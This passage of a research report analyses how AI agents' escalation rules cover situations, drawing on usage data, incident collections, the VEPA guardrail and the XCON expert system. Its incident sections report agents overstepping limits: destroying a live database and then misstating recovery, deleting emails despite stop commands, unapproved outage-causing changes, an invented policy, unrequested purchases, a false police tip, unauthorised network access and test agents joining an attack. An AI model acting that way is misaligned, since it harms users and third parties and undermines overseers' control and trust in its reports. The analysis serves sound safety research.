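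Meanwhile, the number of skills the average agent could use, such as looking up a record or answering a question, rose from two at the beginning of 2025 to six by the end of the year. Retail agents averaged nine during the peak shopping season. The 32% figure can't show whether the rules kept up with the new work.

### Whose agents Salesforce counted

Salesforce included only businesses that had agents in production every month of the period. A business that switched its agent off after a bad month dropped out of the data, so the figures cover only deployments that lasted. The two editions also used different qualifying periods, so they probably covered different businesses. That may explain why Salesforce now says the figure was steady at 32% over a period that began in February 2025, although it earlier gave 22% for that quarter.

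Salesforce has a product to sell, and it presented both results as good news. It attributed the rise to agents getting "better at pinpointing when a human was needed" and took the later lack of change as a sign of deepening trust. Salesforce states some of its other figures loosely. In one place it says that agents handled 170 times more customer-service chats, but on its summary page it says that the *share* of sessions handled by agents grew more than 170-fold, which is possible only if that share started below 0.6%. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reports criticism that another measure in the index, a count of tasks that agents complete, can fail to reveal business results.

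Salesforce also says that agents solved seven in ten chats without human help, which is roughly what remains after subtracting the 32%. If every chat that stays with the agent counts as solved, the figure includes chats in which the customer gave up or the agent confidently applied the wrong rule.

### Four reasons to escalate

An agent may pass a case to a human because a rule required it, the customer asked, the agent tried and failed, or the agent noticed that no rule fitted. Only a case that no rule fitted is a coverage gap. In the invented example below, a business starts with gaps in 40 of every 1,000 conversations, and its agent notices half of them. The other columns show three possible situations a year later, all with an escalation rate of 32%.

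| Per 1,000 conversations | At the start | Gaps rise | Gaps stay constant | Gaps fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule required escalation | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| The customer asked | 120 | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| The agent failed | 80 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| No rule fitted, and the agent noticed | 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| **All escalations** | **320** | **320** | **320** | **320** |
| No rule fitted, and the agent carried on | 20 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
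| **Conversations with a gap** | **40 (4%)** | **120 (12%)** | **40 (4%)** | **20 (2%)** |

Salesforce's index doesn't split its rate by cause, so its figures fit gaps tripling, halving or staying the same. A more capable model can offset a tripling by failing less often at everything else, while new approval rules and more requests for a person can offset a halving. More skills create more situations to cover, since two skills can combine in only one pair and six can combine in 15. But a business may also write rules for a new skill before switching it on.

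The jump from 22% to 32% is just as hard to interpret. If Salesforce's explanation is right, agents began to escalate cases they had mishandled before, and the gap rate may not have changed. Businesses may also have given their agents harder work or required more approvals.

Recording a reason for every handover would help, but the reasons overlap. A customer whose refund fits no rule may get two useless answers and then ask for a person. The log would list the customer's request as the reason, although the missing rule led to the request.

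### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy reports reasons as well as rates. It divides Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. According to Anthropic, new users tend to approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users more often let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption rate can therefore nearly double because people supervise differently, even if the agent meets no more situations that its escalation rules didn't anticipate.

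Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to a summary of the study posted by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals. The table lists the common reasons Claude stopped, and its right-hand column compares them with the failures and gaps at the refund shop.

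| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Closest equivalent at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Silence, or a routine question of taste |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A missing fact |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Silence |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Missing access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A rule working as intended |

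Gaps account for 13% of the stops if only vague requests count, and 48% if every choice between approaches counts too. Many of those choices are probably routine, because a programmer who hasn't said which of two libraries to use may be happy with either. Most of these gaps are also in instructions that a user has just typed, and the user is usually there to fill them, whereas a refund agent's rulebook has to work for customers its authors will never meet.

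Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. User interruptions give some idea of what it missed. In 32% of interruptions, users stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections. Applying that share to the interruption rates suggests that this happened in roughly 1.5% to 3% of turns. Some of those turns will have contained gaps that Claude did not recognise, and others ordinary mistakes. The estimate also excludes problems that users did not notice.

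Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that Claude became more useful to them. It is weaker evidence about how often Claude met situations that no escalation rule anticipated, because a more skilful agent needs fewer corrections under the same instructions.

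The product has also changed since the study. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace these approvals by default on most plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to do the task. As with Waymo's patch after the blackout, a lower escalation rate would not mean fewer gaps in the escalation rules.

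### Ten steps before a person steps in

Many companies limit how much an agent can do without a human. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a human intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five.

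A limit like this leaves fewer steps in which a gap can occur, though it doesn't make gaps rarer per step. At the refund shop's gap rate of 0.5% per action, a ten-step task has about a 5% chance of containing one. If the agent misses it, a person may still catch it at the next check, but only if they look at the right thing, and a human "intervention" may be no more than a routine click.

Few of these deployments were open-ended. Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them had laid out the agent's workflow in advance. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sealed test environment. The teams said they had restricted their agents to make them reliable. Two teams had an automated judge send low-confidence answers to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

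The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the researchers advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey closed in October 2025, and Claude Code's new default suggests that at least some agents now run longer without a person.

### Agents that had a rule

Usage data mostly record agents that stopped, whereas most incidents involve agents that should have stopped but didn't. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out (Fortune, 2025). A freeze on changes was in force. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a story from The Register in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025). These rules covered the case, so the agent appears to have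 broken an existing rule. After the deletion, it wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored his instructions. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real one. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested another explanation by rebuilding the incident offline. In their version, the user asks for a bug fix, and the project's tests happen to use the live database. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes the records. Current models wiped the records in about half the runs. When the tests used a temporary database, none of 15 runs lost records.

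The rebuilt case suggests that an agent can break a freeze without recognizing that the freeze applies to what it is doing. A second, stricter rule about changes would probably do little to stop such an agent. Replit's response fits this explanation, since the company automatically separated development databases from live ones. It also added a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

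*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted more than 200 emails after a user had told it only to suggest which ones to delete. The inbox was long, so the assistant condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost. An audit of the instructions would have found nothing wrong with them. The user noticed the deletions as they happened and repeatedly told the assistant to stop, but this had no effect.

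The cause is less clear in the case of Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon assigned to fix a bug in 2025. Amazon required two people to sign off changes to live systems. The agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, made a change without the sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It appears to have broken the rule, unless Amazon's access rules exempted that engineer and therefore the agent too. In that case, the fault was that rules written for trusted staff worked badly when applied to an agent. Telling which happened would require reading the access rules. Someone must have noticed an outage of that length before long, and the customers it cut off had never dealt with the agent.

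### Agents that had no rule, or the wrong one

In 2025, customers of Cursor, a company that makes coding software, emailed its support agent about a login bug. The agent, which signed its replies "Sam", told them that the company allowed each subscription on only one device. Cursor had no such rule, and the agent had made it up. Customers took the answer as official, complained publicly and reported cancelling their subscriptions. Before the complaints, the support log would presumably have shown only a question and a confident answer.

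A smaller case involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that can use websites. A journalist asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. He hadn't mentioned buying anything. If Operator had a standing rule to confirm purchases, it broke that rule, and the incident isn't an example of a situation that no rule anticipated. Such a rule would be unsurprising, since OpenAI's guide recommends escalating payments to a human. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the purchase but not Operator's rules on payments.

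The false police tip took much longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in its form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The instruction seems to have misfired. It covered the page, and filling in a form is an obvious example task, but nobody at Anthropic would have wanted a false tip in a murder case.

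CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from investigators, but had also made people less likely to notice the agent's mistake.

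Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days later. Its main finding is that in most of the unintended actions it describes, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Since most of them involved a limit already in place, they resemble rule violations more than gaps in the rules.

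Anthropic thinks that clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits could have prevented some of the failures, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic adds that it doesn't rely on clear instructions alone, because ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

### Sorting incidents by cause

Six incidents can illustrate gaps and broken rules, but they can't show how common each is. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 in which an agent's own choice led to the harm or let an attack succeed. Many of these were attacks staged by researchers or tests run by AI companies. An agent caused harm in ordinary use in 72 of them, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Two AI models labelled the cause closest to the agent's decision, and a third settled disagreements.

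| Cause of real-world harm | Incidents (of 72) | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file, system, recipient or amount | 23 | Mostly lack of skill or a missing fact |
| High-impact action that a human process would have checked | 21 | Often silence in the escalation rules |
| Agent went beyond its task | 10 | Silence or a broken rule |
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 7 | A broken rule |
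| Other causes | 11 | Mixed |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the study didn't examine whether a rule covered each case. Under this interpretation, missing escalation rules account for about 29% of the incidents, or 43% if every agent that went beyond its task also lacked a rule. Violations of explicit rules account for 10%.

These shares are rough. Each incident has only one label, so deleting the wrong database counts as a wrong target even if the instructions were also unclear. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it chose the same cause for 55. An agent in the second row may also have broken a company rule that no reporter mentioned. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that agents mostly cause harm by defying clear instructions.

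The researchers also rebuilt 96 of the 199 incidents and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. Every rebuilt case deliberately includes a hazard, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm in deployment. Harm fell when the researchers added a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 2% of runs. Most of the harm still occurred when the researchers restated a rule instead, which suggests that the agents often needed information about the hazard more than another instruction.

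One of the rebuilt cases tests what happens when someone adds a rule for a situation that had none. In July 2026, OpenAI was running security tests on tens of thousands of agents, some of which had impossible tasks. About 1,200 of them found each other on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the offline version, a settings file lists a board and no rule forbids messages. Of 35 agents that couldn't finish their task, 11 asked for help there. In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of 50 agents that couldn't finish their task posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so it can't measure the effect of the rule, but it shows that the rule wasn't enough to stop agents from posting.

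Other studies classify incidents in ways that don't show gaps in the rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded 695 incidents, including many with chatbots, by what went wrong between the person and the system. In 261 of them (38%), the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Because that category depends on the user's understanding, it combines cases that no rule covered with cases where the system broke a rule.

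*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in software that combines several AI components into failures of retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration and integration. It includes only incidents with a documented cause and either a visible effect on users or an alert to the engineer on call. The scheme has no obvious category for an agent that issues thirty unwanted refunds while every component works properly.

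### What incident collections leave out

A collection of incidents shows how many times something went wrong but not how many decision points went well, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic came unusually close to supplying one after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The instructions failed because they said the models were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

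Anthropic found three such incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate, mainly because the second search included much work in which such incidents were unlikely or impossible. Neither rate measures how often agents meet situations that no escalation rule anticipated, since Anthropic was looking only for serious cases of one type.

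Incident collections also over-represent harm that people can see. Data loss was the most common result in the 72 real-world incidents, with 32 cases. People tend to notice a missing database, but not a refund that a manager would have refused. Among the 199 incidents, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. That could reflect more gaps in escalation rules, more agents or more journalists looking for stories about agents.

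Even publicly reported incidents are easy to miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two large repositories. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both. If the repositories had collected incidents independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 53, and together they held 30. The true total is probably higher, because both repositories rely on press coverage and tend to pick up the same well-known cases.

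Some reports are also wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model name. In one case, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The escalation rules themselves are the most serious omission from incident reports when counting situations that no rule anticipated. Wang, Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare deployments by their approval requirements, but reports rarely described these consistently enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that investigators trace each incident through the system's design, the circumstances and the agent's errors, which would require much fuller reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) already requires entries to include details about how the agent failed,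 and marks a detail as missing when the sources don't support it. This makes missing information easier to see, but the registry can't supply rules that companies never published.

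## How agent rulebooks change as rules are added

Measuring whether gaps shrink as people add rules requires the rulebook at several points in time and the cases that came up at each point. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues come closest to this in *VEPA* (2026). They started with an empty rulebook, added rules after each round of cases, and recorded the share of new cases that could be decided using the rules. By the last round, that share was between 80% and 89%, depending on the test.

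### From a mistake to a working rule

VEPA is a *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's actions and allows or refuses each one. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the action into a record with fixed fields, such as who is acting, what data they are using, who will receive it and whether anyone authorised it. Each field takes a value from a fixed list, which includes "unknown".
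2. The rules decide or abstain. One rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data outside the company. If no rule matches the record, VEPA abstains.
3. After each round, VEPA learns the right answers for half of the cases. A second language model then proposes patches for the cases that the rules got wrong or left undecided. A patch can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
4. An ordinary program checks each patched rulebook and rejects it if two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same record. VEPA then picks a surviving version that balances fixing new mistakes against keeping old correct decisions.
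5. A rule takes effect only when enough known cases support it. It needs 13 supporting cases if none contradicts it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

The check in step 4 covers every record that the fields allow, including combinations that no agent has met yet. At the refund shop, a similar check would have found that the fraud rule conflicted with the rule about asking for a person, before any customer exposed the conflict. A manager would still have had to decide which rule should take priority.

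### What the rules left undecided

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three benchmarks of recorded agent behaviour, each with between 817 and 1,476 cases, about half of them unsafe. Coverage of new cases rose throughout and ended at about 80% on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. The share of cases in which VEPA abstained because no rule applied therefore fell from 100% to between 11% and 20%.

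It is harder to tell whether silence would have kept falling. The researchers also ran a mixture of the three benchmarks for 10, 20 and 30 rounds, but the longer runs measured the quality of VEPA's decisions, not how many cases it decided. Those scores barely differed, at about 0.86, 0.87 and 0.85 out of 1. Under a power law with *a* = 2, halving ATBench's 12% silence would require increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to about 4,000, or to about 32,000 with *a* = 1.25.

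VEPA still leaves some cases undecided because it requires 13 supporting cases before it puts a rule in force. ATBench has 1,000 cases and VEPA learns the answers to half of them, so a rule that applies to fewer than about one case in 38 will usually have too little support. The number of rules that passed the checker grew faster than the number in force, and some undecided cases may already have had a rule that lacked enough supporting cases.

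The same caution would delay new rules at the refund shop. If one customer a week has a closed card and staff check half of those cases, a new rule about closed cards would take effect after six months. Even then, VEPA's standard isn't strict, because a rule can pass when there is almost an even chance that it is wrong more than 5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the supporting cases can include the ones that prompted the rule, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is.

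An open-ended deployment would probably be harder to cover with rules. The researchers shuffled the cases before dividing them into rounds, so the last round contains much the same kinds of case as the first, and no new tools or types of customer appear partway through. But most actions in ordinary use are routine and harmless, and a few broad rules might cover many of them.

Because its fields are fixed, VEPA also can't write a rule about a fact that has no field, though it can write one for a new combination of familiar facts. A rule about the hotel's thirty lamps would have to add up a customer's refunds over several orders, and VEPA's rules can't yet express requirements that span several steps.

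### Fewer silences, more wrong answers

An empty rulebook covers no cases, so it produces no wrong decisions. As VEPA's rules began to cover cases, they also led to some wrong decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues measure this with *F1*, a score from 0 to 1. For refusals, F1 combines the share of VEPA's refusals that were right with the share of unsafe actions that it refused, and is low if either share is low. They calculate F1 for allowed actions the same way and average the two scores. On the cases that the rules decided, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, higher than the other systems they tested.

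When safe and unsafe cases are about equally common, F1 is usually close to the share of correct decisions. That gives a rough picture of all the cases at the end of each test:

| Benchmark | Undecided | Decided wrongly | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench-Safety | 20% | about 15% | about 65% |
| ATBench | 12% | about 21% | about 67% |

By the end, the rules left 12% of ATBench cases undecided and got a larger share wrong. About a third of cases still needed attention, but a team that tracked only coverage would count just the undecided ones. Not all of the wrong decisions are misfires, because the language model that fills in the records can misread an action and cause a good rule to give the wrong answer.

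Removing the checker lowered the final F1 by 0.13, the largest drop of any change the researchers tried. Letting every rule take effect at once lowered it by only 0.03. Both tests counted an abstention as an error, so the 0.13 drop includes any additional abstentions as well as worse decisions. The checker also rejects badly formed rules, so conflicts may not explain the whole drop.

New rules can also cause errors in cases that a system used to decide correctly. The researchers took cases that every system in their comparison had decided correctly at first and counted how many each later got wrong. VEPA got 3.8% wrong, even though it is designed to avoid such errors. Two systems that keep their lessons as ordinary text, like a company's written policy, got 7.5% and 8.5% wrong.

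### How conflict can hide behind falling silence

Most agents' rulebooks are in ordinary language, and no program can check them for conflicts as reliably as VEPA's checker can. Suppose the refund shop's rules don't cover 40 of every 10,000 decision points and conflict at another 10. A year and fifty new rules later, they don't cover 10 and conflict at 40. The gap rate is still 0.5%, but a team that counts only uncovered decision points would report a 75% improvement.

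Conflicts between rules are also easier to overlook than situations no rule covers. A careful agent has a reason to stop and ask when no rule applies, but when two rules conflict, it can follow either one and cite it as justification, and the decision will look ordinary in the log.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. When *a* = 2, halving silence takes twice as many rules, which creates about four times as many pairs of rules. When *a* = 1.25, it takes 16 times as many rules, which creates about 256 times as many pairs. Most pairs will never apply to the same request, so actual conflicts should be far fewer, but someone still has to find out which pairs can apply together.

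Rulings on individual cases can also conflict. The tau3-bench answers about upgrading a ticket were opposites, and a team that turned each one into a general rule would have put a contradiction into its rulebook.

### A scheduling agent that asks

VEPA's researchers already knew the right answer to every case, but in most deployments somebody has to supply it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks its user what to do when its policies don't cover a case. The agent invites speakers to a seminar series, tracks their replies and drafts the next emails. The researchers developed its six starting policies with five experts. One policy covers how often to chase people who don't reply.

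In one example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom. No policy mentions Zoom, so the agent asks the organiser, who prefers a talk in person because the audience may be large. The agent then drafts a reply and records the question as a *stop hook*, which marks a situation where it should pause for the user. The user can add a policy to settle similar requests in future.

The two remedies affect the escalation rate differently. A policy such as "offer Zoom only if nobody else can take the slot" lets the agent handle the next request alone. A stop hook also gives the agent a rule to follow, but the organiser gets just as many questions as before, so a deployment can close gaps in its rules without escalating less often.

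Ten people tried DoubleAgents in two sessions with simulated speakers. Between the sessions, their average rating of effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their rating of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.9 to 5.8. One participant made fewer edits to the agent's emails in the second session.

These results suggest that the agent had come to fit its users better, but participants had also had time to get used to the software. The ratings don't measure how many situations still fell outside the policies or how often users had to step in.

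One organiser who used DoubleAgents for a seminar series in autumn 2025 still met new patterns when she used it for another in spring 2026, even though she had policies and email templates from the first. For example, some senior academics replied late or vaguely asked her to check back the next month, so she changed the policies to leave longer between reminders. This is only one person's experience, but seminar scheduling is a far narrower job than most open-ended deployments, so their rulebooks may also keep needing changes.

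The agent has to notice a gap in the policies before it can ask about it. Long and colleagues tested this with 100 messages, some of which the policies didn't cover. The part of the system that looks for gaps judged 93% of the messages correctly when it could consult the policies and 88% when it couldn't. The 7% it misjudged with the policies available could be missed gaps, which would go unrecognised, or needless questions.

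Choosing the right policy was harder. In 30 situations from the user study, the agent had only a small set of policies to choose from, and its choices scored an F1 of 0.70 against the policies users had approved.

### How programmers edit their agents' instructions

Coding agents leave the best public record of how rulebooks change. Many software projects keep a text file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads when it starts work. The file might tell the agent how to run the tests or what style to write in. Because projects save every version of their files, researchers can see each edit.

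*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 instruction files for coding agents from 1,925 projects. Programmers had later edited between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the agent. Of 100 randomly chosen edits that the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and at most 19 removed any. A typical edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while a typical edit deleted fewer than 15 words for every agent.

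The files mostly grow. Programmers may add an instruction after an agent makes a mistake, but also after the project adopts a new tool, or just to describe the code better. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that edits to the same file usually come a day or more apart. They take this as a sign that programmers are responding to new needs, since someone correcting a faulty instruction would probably try several versions within an hour. That is plausible, but a programmer might also wait to correct an instruction until the agent repeats the mistake the next day.

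Some edits clearly fix something. One changed a setup command from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. The old instruction was clear but apparently wrong, which makes it a misfire. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) quotes another edit, which says the agent "shall no longer call stylecheck.sh", a script that an earlier instruction had presumably told it to run.

If a rulebook eventually ran out of gaps to fill, edits should become rarer as it ages. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* found that only 10 of the AGENTS.md files it studied, or 6%, had at least ten saved versions, but those ten files accounted for 37% of all the changes. The files with fewer versions may have few gaps, be new, or have owners who stopped paying attention. The ten frequently edited files show that some projects keep finding something to change.

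In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) propose to separate these explanations by classifying more than 10,000 edits as corrections or enhancements and examining when each type occurs. A falling share of corrections would be some evidence that gaps were becoming rarer, although programmers can correct only the gaps they notice.

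These files contain little about when an agent should stop. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues sorted the contents of 332 files into 16 categories, none of which is about escalation. Testing appeared in 76% of the files and security in only 15%. Programmers seem to write down mainly what the agent needs to get its work done. Many risky actions therefore have no rule, unless the agent's own software has one.

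### Rulebooks that change without an edit

A rule can also become wrong when what it describes changes. If an instruction file lists the folder that holds the payment code and a programmer moves that folder, the instruction is out of date even though nobody edited it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) checks claims like this in 3,602 instruction files against the code as it changes. Half of those files are longer than 142 lines, so programmers have a lot to keep current.

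Updates to an agent's software can also change which rules are in force. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of about 6,000 projects, notes that on 18 September 2026 Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in projects that had no CLAUDE.md. In the census, 42% of projects had only an AGENTS.md file. The update gave Claude Code a new set of instructions on those projects, some of which the projects' programmers may have written for a different agent.

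Another 2,388 projects had both files. In 1,722 of them, one file relies on the other, for example by importing its text, so programmers can make most changes in one place. In the other 666, programmers have to keep two sets of instructions consistent. If a programmer adds a rule to only one file, two agents working on the same code will follow different rules. Neither agent would detect the conflict, because each may read only its own file.

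### When more instructions help less

The first few rules can make a large difference. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) tested an IBM agent on 26 office tasks with different numbers of written policies.

| Policies | Tasks completed | Gain per added policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | – |
| 2 | 71.8% | 12.8 percentage points |
| 5 | 78.2% | 2.1 percentage points |

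One policy told the agent which questions were beyond its abilities. Without this policy, the agent tried to answer them by asking for irrelevant details or using unrelated tools. Once it had the policy, it declined to answer, and several tasks went from failing in all three runs to succeeding in all three.

The gain per policy fell sharply after the first two, as would be expected if the researchers addressed the most common problems first. But there were only 26 tasks, and the policies appear to target failures on those same tasks, so they might help less with new ones. Five policies are also too few to show what happens in a rulebook with hundreds.

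Each new rule that applies to a request is another rule the agent can break. Suppose an agent follows each relevant instruction 99% of the time, and its lapses are independent. It will follow all of ten instructions in 90% of cases, all of 100 in 37%, and all of 500 in less than 1%. The example is simplified, since real lapses aren't independent and few requests involve hundreds of instructions at once. Breaking an existing rule isn't a coverage gap, but a team that responds to each lapse by adding another rule could make the problem worse.

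Researchers need to know which instructions an agent had when it acted to tell whether it broke a rule or had no rule for the situation. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) matches 10,763 code changes made by coding agents with the exact version of the instructions in force at the time. The data include 676 versions from 307 projects.

More text also costs money. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that instruction files generally don't help coding agents complete more tasks but add over 20% to the cost of running the model. The files can still be useful. For example, a project may want an agent to run every test before saving a change, even if this takes extra work and the code would have been correct anyway. *Agent Skill Evolution* also cites a study by McMillan that found no effect of a file's structure on how well agents followed it, so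 reorganizing a long rulebook may not make agents follow it better.

One remedy is to show the agent only the rules it needs. IBM's system stores its policies separately and adds most of them only when a request matches certain keywords or has a similar meaning. This keeps the instructions short, but the matching can fail. In IBM's demonstration, one policy blocks a request to delete every customer contact. The researchers imagine an attacker who rewords a destructive request to get past that policy. A second policy, triggered by the tool the agent is about to use, stops the request until a person approves it.

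The reworded request would appear in the log as a case no rule covered, since no blocking policy fired, but the rulebook already had a rule against it. Writing another rule for each new wording would never end. Checking the action itself works better here, because a deletion is the same action however the customer describes it.

### Replacing rules with principles

Anthropic has tried to keep Claude's constitution manageable by moving from a list of separate rules towards relying on the model's judgement. After a change like this, the number of rules is a poor guide to how many situations the rulebook covers.

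A principle such as "avoid serious harm" applies to almost any request, but readers can disagree about what it requires, just as the models in He and colleagues' study often disagreed about the earlier rules. If a company replaces narrow rules with broad principles, its agents may therefore report fewer missing rules while basing more of their decisions on interpretations the company has never checked.

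## Decades of patching in expert systems and flight emergency checklists

Most rulebooks for AI agents are too new to show whether their gaps keep shrinking over many years. *Expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, have longer histories. Digital Equipment Corporation began using one, XCON, in January 1980 to plan the assembly of the computers its customers ordered. By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year.

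### A different computer in almost every order

Digital let its customers choose from about 420 components for one model of its VAX computer, so most orders were one of a kind. Somebody had to add any missing parts and work out where everything would go in the cabinets. McDermott describes building a program, originally called R1, for this job at Carnegie Mellon University in *The Formative Years* (1981).

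Each rule covered one step. For example, one rule made the program check for panel space once it had found enough free slots for a certain kind of circuit board. A typical order took about 1,000 steps. Because the rules applied to steps rather than whole orders, the program could often handle a combination of parts that nobody had ordered before with its existing rules.

When two rules matched and one was a more specific version of the other, the program used the more specific one. When no rule matched, it treated the current part of the job as finished and moved on. It therefore could not distinguish a missing rule from completed work and request help.

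McDermott gives the number of rules up to 1980. The later figures come from Soloway and colleagues and from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital employee.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
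| 1983–84 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the US, and some other machines |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years of growth |

After seeing the prototype's mistakes, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. In fact it had about a third, because special situations required twice as many rules as the basic task. Digital's specialists swore that they had explained everything relevant to two parts of the job, but later turned out to be wrong. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply some of their knowledge only when a mistake showed them what the program lacked.

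These patches often covered more than the mistake that prompted them. When an expert explained an error, McDermott could usually write one rule to correct it and several more for related situations the expert had mentioned.

The program could still do as much after the drop to 500 rules. Adding rules one at a time had left duplicates and clusters of narrow rules that a single general rule could replace. Four people rewrote the program in a newer language, which took about four months of work in total. They removed about 150 rules by simplifying and generalising, and another 150 that the new design didn't need. They added about 50, half of them for new abilities.

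### New demands and missed cases

McDermott's account of the second half of 1980 separates the reasons for about 350 new rules.

| Reason for the new rules | Rules added (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Planning orders with missing parts in two ways | 50 |
| Following a customer's special requirements | 100 |
| Arranging the cabinets in a room | 100 |
| Supplying knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing | 100 |

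By this count, 29% of the growth came from missed cases and the rest from new abilities. Room planning was one of the new abilities. Before the program had it, it put all the cabinets in a straight line, as if the customer's room were endlessly long.

The first row is harder to classify. About 20% of orders lacked a necessary part, and the program always added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the assembly plants preferred to build what they could while they asked the customer about the missing part. After a plant manager complained in July 1980, the developers made the program produce a second plan without the added parts. The old rule was clear but gave a result that its users didn't want, so this was arguably a misfire. Counting it as a misfire would raise the share of rules that repaired gaps to 43%.

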